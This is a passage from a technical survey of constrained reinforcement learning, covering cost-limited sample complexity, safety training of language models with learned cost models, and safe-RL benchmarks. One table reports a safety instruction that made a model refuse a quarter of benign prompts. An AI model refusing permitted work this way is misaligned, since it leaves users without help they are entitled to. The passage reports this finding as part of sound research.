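### How much more data zero violation requires

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data it takes to find a good policy in a finite problem with a cost limit. They assume a simulator that can generate the next state for any state and action on request. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples is:

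- SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²), if the final policy may exceed the limit by up to ε
- SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² m²), if it may not exceed the limit at all

In both cases, the policy's reward must be within ε of the optimum. The slack m is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. The first figure is the same as for a problem without constraints, so with a small tolerance the constraint adds almost nothing to it. The second is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)² m²). With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, m can be at most 100. The factor is 4 for m = 50, 100 for m = 10 and 10,000 for m = 1. Vaswani and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for the strict case, so no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

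To satisfy the constraint strictly, the agent has to aim below the limit by as much as its cost estimate might be wrong, and this margin reduces its reward. The delivery robot loses 20 units of reward per collision of margin, so if it may lose at most 0.01 in reward per trip, its margin can be at most 0.0005 collisions. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the limit itself, an error of 0.01 would have been acceptable. The strict version therefore needs an estimate 20 times as precise, which takes about 400 times as much data.

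*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) removes the need for a simulator. The agent learns by running complete episodes of H steps. It needs about SAH³/ε² episodes if the returned policy may violate the constraint slightly, and about SAH⁵/(ε²m²) if it may not. As in the work with a simulator, "zero violation" applies only to the policy the algorithm returns. The agent may exceed the limit while collecting data, so these figures do not account for keeping exploration safe. DOPE's bound does, but only for agents that start with a safe baseline.

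## Language models trained with a learned cost

A language model that answers questions is also a policy. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the answer, the reward is the answer's helpfulness and the cost is its harmfulness. Some methods instead treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action. No sensor measures helpfulness or harmfulness, so developers train two more networks to predict them from the judgements of people or of other AI models.

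The usual starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which needs only a reward model. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps it close to its starting version, because the text gets worse when training maximises the learned reward alone.

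Harmful answers during training do little damage, since no user reads them. The developer normally releases the last model, so that model's safety matters most. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) therefore uses optimistic updates, like those of Ding and colleagues, to make the last model converge.

### Safe RLHF: separate labels for help and harm

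An annotator who gives a single preference has to decide whether a full answer to a dangerous question is better or worse than a refusal. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by asking for separate judgements. Annotators first marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 67 per cent of safety judgements, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset labelled this way, found no significant correlation between the learned helpfulness score and the safety label, so a helpfulness score cannot be used to measure harm.

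The cost model gives each answer a number, C, and learns from both kinds of safety judgement:

- probability that answer A is more harmful than answer B = σ(C(A) − C(B))
- probability that answer A is unsafe = σ(C(A))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so a cost of 0 means a 50 per cent chance that the answer is unsafe, and a cost of 2 means an 88 per cent chance. Comparisons alone would determine only the differences between costs, because adding 5 to every cost would leave the predicted comparisons unchanged. It would, however, change what a limit of zero means. The safe and unsafe labels fix the zero point.

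Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average cost instead.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model without safety training, in three rounds. In each round, they collected and labelled new answers, trained new reward and cost models, and then ran reinforcement learning. From the second round on, researchers also searched by hand for prompts that still produced harmful answers. Annotators judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for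 the other, and the moderate ones improved both less than the multiplier did.

The cost model's accuracy on test answers fell from 95.6 per cent in the first round to about 85 per cent in the next two, after the hand-made attacks were added to the data. Errors of this size matter more as the language model gets safer. For example, if 2.45 per cent of answers are harmful and the cost model misjudges 14 per cent of both harmful and harmless answers, it flags about 16 per cent of all answers, and fewer than one in seven of those flags is correct.

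### Very safe answers can pay for harmful ones

Safe RLHF allows negative costs, unlike most of the robot tasks, so a very safe answer can offset a harmful one when costs are averaged. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. If a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though a cost of 5 means that the second answer is 99 per cent likely to be unsafe. The offset is also far too large for the reduction in risk. Lowering an answer's cost from −5 to −10 offsets 5 units of cost elsewhere, but it only reduces that answer's own risk from 0.7 per cent to almost nothing.

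Peng and colleagues' method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces the cost C with max(0, C). Safe answers then count as zero, so the average can be zero only if no answer is unsafe. The excess-cost limit for robots works the same way but allows a small tolerance. RePO allows none, so the penalty weight can never fall, and Peng and colleagues cap it. In each batch, RePO trains the model on safe answers for helpfulness alone and on unsafe ones for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost.

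To show the difference, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost did not make the model any safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. The table shows the share of safe answers in their main comparison. SACPO learns directly from preference pairs, without reinforcement learning.

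| Method | Alpaca-7B: cost model | Alpaca-7B: GPT-4 | Llama 3.2-3B: cost model | Llama 3.2-3B: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44% | 24% | 42% | 22% |
| Safe RLHF | 91% | 51% | 77% | 46% |
| SACPO | 81% | 60% | 54% | 25% |
| RePO | 96% | 72% | 91% | 69% |

RePO also slightly raised the helpfulness score of both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. Alpaca trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −12.5, far below the limit, but still gave unsafe answers to 9 per cent of the prompts.

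The "cost model" columns come from the same cost model that supplied RePO's training signal, so GPT-4's judgements are the better evidence. RePO also ranks first under GPT-4, but GPT-4 judged many more of its answers unsafe than the cost model did. Some of that gap may come from the prompts, since GPT-4 judged a partly different set.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model and the starting model, compares them quantile by quantile, and requires a minimum total improvement. A designer can give the worst quantiles more weight. The requirement ignores any quantile that gets worse, so on its own it allows a model to improve at some quantiles while getting worse at others. The researchers report that these losses usually shrink towards zero during training.

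RAD's gains over Safe RLHF were modest. The cost model classified 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 88 to 97 per cent for the seven versions of RAD. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, the version that weights the tail exponentially gave the less harmful answer in 28 per cent of comparisons with Safe RLHF and the more harmful one in 20 per cent. The version with equal weights did slightly worse than Safe RLHF.

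### A test before release

None of these methods checks the finished model against a confidence bound. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a check:

1. Reserve some prompts and train on the rest, with a limit on the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation.
2. Let the trained model answer the m reserved prompts, and compute the mean cost and the standard deviation s.
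3. Accept the model only if mean + t s/√m is at or below the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the accepted probability of releasing a model whose true average is over the limit. With δ = 10 per cent, 4,000 reserved prompts and a standard deviation of 10, the measured average must be at least about 0.2 below the limit. The extra caution in step 1 makes the model more likely to pass.

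In 30 trials with a small model, every candidate passed the test and was within the limit on a large separate dataset. This result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent, just under the promised maximum of 10 per cent. Because no candidate exceeded the limit, the trials did not show whether the test would catch one that did. In single runs at five increasingly strict limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

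The guarantee covers only the average cost, so a model that answers nine prompts in ten at a cost of −10 and the tenth at 15 passes easily. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompt as in the test, though Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase requests to evade detection. Finally, it takes the cost model as given. They trained theirs on comparisons alone, without the labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so an average below zero does not mean the same thing as it does there.

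### A budget for each answer

Another approach controls the language model's answer as it is generated, without changing the model's weights. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each answer a safety budget and track how much remains, as Sauté RL does for robots. They assume that costs are never negative, so a harmless sentence cannot restore the budget that a harmful one used up.

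InferenceGuard uses beam search. It samples several continuations of the text, a block of tokens at a time, and keeps the most promising. A small critic reads the language model's internal state and predicts whether the finished answer will stay within the safety limit and how well it will do the task. The search heavily penalizes any continuation predicted to exceed the limit. If no sample is safe, the search tries again, avoiding the failed tokens at the same positions.

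91.04 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers and all of those from Beaver-7B-v3, the final Safe RLHF model, stayed within a cost budget of 10. Earlier search methods modified to subtract a multiple of the cost often had a reasonable average cost but exceeded the budget on individual answers.

As with Sauté RL, "almost surely" describes an ideal policy, not the working system: about one Alpaca answer in eleven went over budget. What counts as safe again depends on the cost model. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, to future work. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also keeps the model frozen, but trades reward off against cost instead of using a budget.

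### When the scorer gets the average wrong

Like the cost critics in the robot experiments, a cost model can rank answers correctly and still push the multiplier to the wrong value if its average is wrong. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of this problem. It uses a small open model that reads both images and text. The model was meant to give harmful help on at most 10 per cent of harmful prompts and to refuse at most 10 per cent of benign ones. A separate open model, not trained for the task, estimated the probabilities of harmful help and refusal.

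The first difficulty came from the learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to each prompt and standardises their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. On a harmful prompt, an answer with harm probability p has a reward of 1 − (1 + λ)p. Two answers with harm probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 therefore have rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 when λ is 0, and 0 and −4 when λ is 9. Standardising turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so the multiplier λ has no effect. In Han's runs it climbed above 3, and harm was no lower than without a limit. The remedy in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* is to standardise reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier.

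The second difficulty was bias in the scorer. If the scorer overstates a rate by b, the multiplier can settle only where the true rate is b below the limit. Han's scorer estimated the refusal rate for benign prompts at 18 per cent when the labelled rate was 2 per cent. A limit of 10 per cent could not be met, because the true rate would have had to be −6 per cent. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and discouraged refusals, which worked against the limit on harm.

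To correct the bias, Han used about 200 labelled training answers for each question to fit a non-decreasing function from the scores to the observed rates. The penalty and the multiplier update use the corrected scores. The basic reward uses the raw scores, because the fitted function has flat steps that would hide small differences between answers. The table shows averages over three training runs, except in the last row, which involves no training. HADES is a benchmark of attacks hidden in images, and neither training nor calibration used it.

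| Method | Harmful answers, main test | Harmful answers, HADES | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, raw scores | 7.6% | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 12.8% | 4.0% |
| Safety instruction only | 5.0% | 12.4% | 25% |

The main test had 1,037 adversarial prompts, and the corrected version was safer than plain GRPO in every run. Instructing the model to decline harmful requests worked as well against harm, but the model then refused a quarter of the 100 benign prompts.

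A further experiment isolated the effect of bias by cubing every probability from a second scorer, which lowered their average but preserved the ranking of the answers. The multiplier fell to zero, and 12.2 per cent of answers were harmful, compared with 7.5 per cent with the original scores.

In one corrected run, labelled harm near the end of training was 3.2 per cent, well below the permitted 10, so the limits did not precisely determine the harm rate. The evaluation relied mainly on another language model, which missed 28 per cent of the answers that a human annotator considered harmful, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. A user who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed than the table suggests. With three attempts per prompt, correction lowered the rate of successful attacks from 19.2 to 10.3 per cent.

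### Agents that use tools

An agent that can send emails or run programs can do harm before it writes a final answer. *RUBAS* (2026) therefore scores whole sequences of actions on the choice of tools, the arguments passed to them, the safety of the response, and helpfulness. Training on these scores improved safety on several benchmarks while preserving usefulness. However, the method uses safety as a reward and sets no explicit safety limit.

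*CAPO* (2026) sets limits, each with its own multiplier, but changes only the agent's written instructions. Another language model rewrites the instructions, and the multipliers determine which version is best. Methods with fixed penalties failed to stay within the limits across different kinds of task, as earlier experiments with robots suggested they would. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies constrained GRPO to models that turn images and instructions into robot movements and trains them inside a learned world model.

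### Does a learned cost only move the problem?

Even with a learned cost, one can object that constraints only move the alignment problem (making an agent do what people intend) from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues replied in part by conjecturing that prohibitions are easier to learn and to transfer. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but their rule against striking people applies to both. Specifying separately what to do and what not to do should also narrow the search and so reduce the data needed.

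The evidence from language models supports judging help and harm separately more than it supports the idea that prohibitions are easier. Annotators in the Safe RLHF study agreed more often when they judged the two separately, but they agreed slightly less about safety than about helpfulness. In two of the three rounds, the cost model also ranked pairs of answers less accurately than the reward model.

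There is some evidence that learned cost models transfer to new settings. Peng and colleagues used a cost model from the Safe RLHF project to train a different language model, Llama 3.2-3B. GPT-4 judged 69 per cent of the resulting answers safe, up from 22 per cent. Han's scorer had no training for its task, yet the language model trained with it resisted unfamiliar attacks. But the scorer's average error on harm shifted as the language model learned, so Han had to collect labels throughout a training run. A cost limit depends on both the zero point and the average of the scores, and either may fail to transfer even when the ranking of harms does.

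These experiments all transferred a cost between models or between sets of prompts, within the single task of answering questions. The conjecture is about transfer between tasks, and none of the experiments compared how well a cost and a reward transfer that way. The rule against striking people is also an unusually easy case, because the harm looks much the same whatever the robot is building. The harm in a tool call depends on what the tool does, and a cost model trained only on written answers has had no examples of that harm to learn from.

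## How the methods are compared, and what the comparisons show

Researchers who propose a safe learning algorithm usually also run the experiments that compare it with other algorithms, and the new algorithm usually performs best. A shared benchmark with fixed tasks and measures makes it harder to choose a comparison that favors the new algorithm. The best-known benchmark in this field is Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019.

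### Safety Gym

Safety Gym has three robots: Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing the highlighted button among several, and pushing a box to a goal. The robot must stay out of marked areas on the ground and avoid touching fragile vases, fixed pillars, the wrong buttons and fast-moving objects called gremlins. Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels, with no hazards, some hazards or many. This gives 27 environments, 18 with constraints. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

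Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so the cost limit of 25 in the original experiments allows 2.5 per cent of steps to be unsafe. Many later papers kept this limit.

Ray and colleagues measure the final policy's return (its total reward per episode), its violation of the cost limit, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per training step. A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit. They include all cost, not just the excess over the limit, reasoning that equal costs usually mean equal risk. They acknowledge that the cost rate can't distinguish a policy that swings between costs of 0 and 50 from one that stays at 25.

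The table shows their results averaged over the 18 environments, with three training runs in each. All figures are relative to PPO without constraints. Violation is the amount by which a method's cost exceeds the limit, divided by the same amount for PPO. With a limit of 25 and a PPO cost of 125, for example, a violation of 0.593 would mean a cost of about 84, and a violation of 0.026 a cost of about 28.

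| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Under the benchmark's rules, an agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that keeps it, so CPO ranks below both multiplier methods despite its higher return. But the multiplier methods gave up much of their return for safety, and results varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. With Point, TRPO with a multiplier kept 57 per cent of PPO's return and almost met the limit. With Doggo, a walking robot, PPO with a multiplier had a return of zero. It had probably not learned to reach its goals at all, which would also keep it away from many hazards. CPO kept 55 per cent of PPO's return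 with Doggo, but its violation was slightly worse than that of unconstrained PPO.

### Why CPO did so much worse than in 2017

In the 2017 experiments, CPO had stayed close to its limits while the learned multiplier overshot during training. Joshua Achiam was first author of the CPO paper and also co-wrote the benchmark, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the benchmark's results.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to errors in its approximations, and infer that the new environments are harder than the ones in which it had been tested. In the 2017 Circle task, for instance, the edges of the safe strip never moved, whereas Safety Gym rearranges its hazards in every episode. Ray and colleagues also left out the learned failure predictor that had given CPO a safety margin in 2017. For the Point and Car robots, they used 30,000 steps per update, compared with 50,000 or 100,000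 in 2017, so CPO's cost estimates were noisier. They did not test these explanations separately.

Later results support the idea that a method's performance depends on the task. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on a maintained interface to its physics simulator and added robots, camera-only tasks, tasks for several agents and a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball. They also added velocity tasks, in which a robot earns reward for running but incurs a cost above a set speed. An overlapping group wrote OmniSafe, a library of algorithms. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists results for 16 safe methods on 14 of these tasks, again with a cost limit of 25. CPO met the cost limit in all six velocity tasks, where the set speed is the same in every episode, but exceeded it in all eight navigation tasks.

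The multiplier methods were less reliable than the 2019 table suggests. In OmniSafe's results, PPO with a multiplier exceeded the limit in five of the eight navigation tasks and TRPO with a multiplier in six, although some of these violations were tiny.

### One algorithm, several scores

*Safety-Gymnasium* came with a library, SafePO, which Ji and colleagues compared with two older ones. Safety Starter Agents is the code OpenAI published for Safety Gym, and RL-Safety-Algorithms is an independent library. Each cell in the table gives the return as a share of PPO's, followed by the cost as a multiple of the limit.

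| Algorithm and task | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, CarGoal | 0.78 / 1.63 | 0.94 / 2.49 | 0.46 / 1.25 |
| CPO, PointGoal | 0.78 / 1.10 | 0.81 / 1.99 | 0.28 / 2.05 |
| CPO, Humanoid velocity | 0.71 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.19 | 0.36 / 0.83 |
| TRPO with multiplier, PointGoal | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.33 / 0.72 |
| TRPO with multiplier, Humanoid velocity | 0.72 / 2.38 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.71 / 0.79 |

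These differences are as large as those between algorithms, and they can reverse a ranking. Ji and colleagues divide each algorithm's average return over ten tasks by its average cost. In SafePO, CPO scores 0.56 and TRPO with a multiplier scores 0.51. In the other two libraries, CPO scores lower, with 0.27 against 0.40 and 0.17 against 0.46. Ji and colleagues developed SafePO, so they may have known how to get the best results from it.

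Results also vary between libraries when there is no constraint. OmniSafe compares ordinary PPO, without any cost limit, in three general libraries. From lowest to highest, the returns were 38, 113 and 274 on the Swimmer velocity task and 3,507, 5,075 and 6,299 on HalfCheetah. No library was best on both tasks.

OmniSafe's results can also be misleading. In six of the eight navigation tasks, the safe method with the highest return was one of two algorithms that end the episode when the cost budget runs out. Their average cost was often exactly 25.00, with a standard deviation of zero. Ending the episode caps its cost, even if the robot is driving dangerously at that moment. This method is reasonable if a real robot can stop safely at any time. Otherwise, the low cost is a product of the simulator's rules.

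### A benchmark with the same optimiser throughout

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) removes one source of variation by building every safety method on TRPO, with the same network size and training procedure. Its benchmark has eight robots, including a drone and two robot arms, and adds "ghosts", hazards that move towards the robot. It sets the cost target to zero.

None of the main constrained learning methods reliably reached zero cost. In four representative tests, methods based on a multiplier or barrier were the safest but gave up a lot of reward on complex robots. CPO and the related PCPO kept most of the reward but were less safe on more complex robots, much as in Safety Gym. Methods that correct each action worked well on simple robots and robot arms but failed on the four-legged Ant. Zhao and colleagues found the original safety layer's linear model too inaccurate for Ant.

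With a target of zero, a multiplier can never fall, so some of the reward that the multiplier methods lost may be due to the target and not to the method. Testing at several targets would help show whether it is.

### Twenty-five fixed multipliers

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026). They trained PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They repeated each setting in ten independent runs, each with its own seed, which fixes the random choices in a run. They rescaled the gradients so that a multiplier of 1 gave reward and cost equal weight.

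This produced a curve of return against cost for each task. The steeper the curve, the more return is lost when the cost limit is tightened slightly. On PointCircle the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. On PointButton it has almost the same slope throughout. On Hopper it is steep up to about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. In theory, the best achievable return is a concave function of the limit, so the slope should never increase. Hopper's second steep stretch therefore probably comes from imperfect training or from the smoothing of the curve.

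A limit of 25 is thus demanding on one task and easy on another. To see whether this affects the choice of algorithm, Spoor and colleagues compared three ways of setting the multiplier (the best fixed value from the first experiment, the classical update, and PID control) at two limits per task. With ten seeds each, this brought the total to 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours. The table shows return and cost, averaged over the last 5 per cent of training.

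| Task | Limit | Fixed multiplier | Classical update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| PointCircle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| PointGoal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| PointButton | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| PointButton | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
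| PointPush | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| PointPush | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 429 | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 / 410 | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 |
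| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

A method wins a comparison if it has the highest return among the methods that stay within the limit. The classical update wins seven of the 16 comparisons, PID six and the fixed multiplier two. The remaining comparison, PointGoal with a limit of 25, has no winner because all three methods exceed the limit. On the four navigation tasks, PID wins three at a limit of 25 and the classical update wins three at a limit of 10, so a researcher who tested only one of these limits would recommend a different method depending on which they chose.

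In experiments by Spoor and colleagues, a fixed multiplier controlled cost only loosely. Cost exceeded the limit seven times, and on PointCircle most of the budget of 25 went unused. Spoor and colleagues write that the optimal multiplier should in theory reproduce the constrained solution. This claim is the scalarisation fallacy.

Some wins are too narrow to mean much. On PointPush with a limit of 25, the classical update counts as a failure because its average cost was 25.35, but the standard error over ten seeds is about 0.75. Results can also vary widely between runs. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the winning fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. The researchers tested PID with only one set of gains and no derivative term, so a better-tuned controller might win more often. They recommend that future tests use at least one limit from a steep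 part of each task's curve and one from a flatter part.

Benchmarks with other tasks also have no overall winner. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which uses problems from operations research, found no algorithm that was best on both reward and constraint satisfaction. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe methods on eight simulated robot tasks, and none was best on all of them. Learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

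### Planning against trained policies

The standard benchmark tables give little information about planning. *GUARD* deliberately leaves out methods that use a dynamics model, and all seven safe methods in *CRAX* learn without one. Comparisons between methods with and without a dynamics model come mostly from papers that introduce a new planner or world model.

Methods that use a model usually need far less experience than those that don't, about 400 times less in the planning experiments by Liu and colleagues. Models can also reduce violations during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) used a learned model to improve its policy and matched the performance of several model-free safe methods with far fewer violations. Ray and colleagues had expected this because an agent that learns only from fresh experience must keep having accidents to learn about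 them.

A trained policy takes less computing time than model predictive control. In a driving study, *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026), a PPO policy took 0.71 milliseconds per decision at an intersection. A combination of model predictive control and reinforcement learning took 38.36 milliseconds, nearly all of it for the predictive controller. Both were within the 100 milliseconds available, so the difference had no practical effect in this study.

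A study of home heating comes closest to a fair comparison. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) tested a predictive controller and two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on the same simulated house with a heat pump. Each had to use little energy while keeping the temperature within a comfort band. The researchers tested all three with 12 different penalty weights for discomfort, and again with the comfort band as a hard constraint. They tuned each learning algorithm separately for each penalty weight.

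At the largest of the 12 weights, the three algorithms differed by at most 2 per cent in energy use. Changing from a penalty to a hard constraint changed energy use by 7 to 33 per cent, so how the designer stated the requirement affected energy use more than whether the controller planned or learned. Earlier comparisons in building control disagree about whether planning or learning is better. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that each of these comparisons used only one formulation per method, so they could not separate the effect of the method from that of the formulation.

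The predictive controller's model was fitted to two weeks of ordinary operation, whereas each learner trained on 1.2 million steps of 15 minutes, or about 34 years. But the predictive controller also needed an engineer's description of how heat flows through the house, and it received perfect forecasts of the weather and of the heat given off by the occupants. The house had no cooling, so no controller could always stay within the band, and the "hard constraint" was in effect a very large penalty.

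There seems to be no equivalent study for robots that must avoid collisions, comparing a planner, a trained policy and a safety filter on the same tasks with the same sensors. The benchmark of provably safe methods compared only filters, and the planners of Liu and colleagues did not use Safety Gym's standard lidar. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) lists further restrictions: one earlier model-based method depends on lidar data generated by hand, the robust cross-entropy planner has no memory, and world models like SafeDreamer's struggle with large continuous spaces. Model-based methods need so much less experience that some unfairness in the comparison would not erase their advantage. Their advantage in training violations is less certain, because it depends on what the model knows before training starts.

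### A safety gain with several possible causes

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, show how much the meaning of a result can depend on its controls. They added CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a description, to PPO with a multiplier. Scores for descriptions of good driving added a bonus to the reward, and scores for descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" were used in the multiplier update. In the hardest setting of a driving simulator, the share of episodes with a cost above four times the limit fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent (95 per cent interval for the change, −21.8 to −3.2 points).

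Several checks count against the explanation that the gain came from CLIP warning the agent of collisions before they happened. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the recorded multiplier updates without the CLIP term, the multiplier never changed by more than 0.0004. On a separate racing task, the CLIP scores did not rise in the 40 steps before a collision. The gain also did not extend to the easiest driving setting, where the share of very costly episodes rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent.

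Some of the gain may also have come from driving less. In the hardest setting, 28.6 per cent of the new method's episodes had no cost and hardly any reward, compared with 5.2 per cent for the baseline. The problem is extreme in the racing task, where none of 1,000 test episodes completed the first stage of the route, and differences in average cost between methods closely followed how far their cars travelled.

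In the racing task, too, whether the new method looks safer depends on the baseline. The new method had very high-cost episodes 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 18.3 per cent for a baseline with different training settings and 2.5 per cent for one with matching settings. Tetteh and Fleming draw no conclusion about safety from either comparison, because the matched baseline had only two runs and neither method solved the task.

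They also retrained the same configuration in the hardest driving setting, and the share of very costly episodes differed by 8.2 points between the two sets of runs, compared with an original improvement of 12.2 points. They conclude that the direction of the improvement is detectable, but its size is imprecise and its cause is unknown.

### Seeds, tuning and simulators

Studies throughout the field use too few runs. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. If the two methods perform equally well, there is still a 1 in 20 chance that every run of the new method will beat every run of the old one. Tomilin and colleagues found that confidence intervals narrow quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and they used ten. This was practical because their simulator runs on a graphics processor, and agents train in it up to 200 times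 faster than in comparable older benchmarks.

Running more seeds does not correct for uneven tuning. The best of many settings tends to look better than it is, and a baseline run only once with its default settings does not get this advantage. Ray and colleagues warned that they had tuned their baselines by hand and that the scores did not represent the best each method could do. Searching equally for good settings for every method, then testing the chosen settings in fresh runs, would remove most of this bias.

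Average cost is still the usual measure of safety, although it is a poor guide to the worst episodes, as the quantile table of Sootla and colleagues showed. In OmniSafe's results for CarGoal, FOCOPS has an average cost of 31.7 with a standard deviation of 93.5. Kanwar and colleagues report the probability that an episode is safe, which is closer to what an operator needs to know. Papers should report this probability alongside a measure of task progress, since a robot that stands still can get a perfect safety score.

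Nearly all of these results come from simulators. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to complex real applications, and the hardware tests in the papers discussed earlier mostly consist of five to twenty runs. The limits used in simulation would also be hard to accept on real machines. A Point robot that met Safety Gym's limit on average over 10 million training steps could still spend 250,000 of them in unsafe contact.
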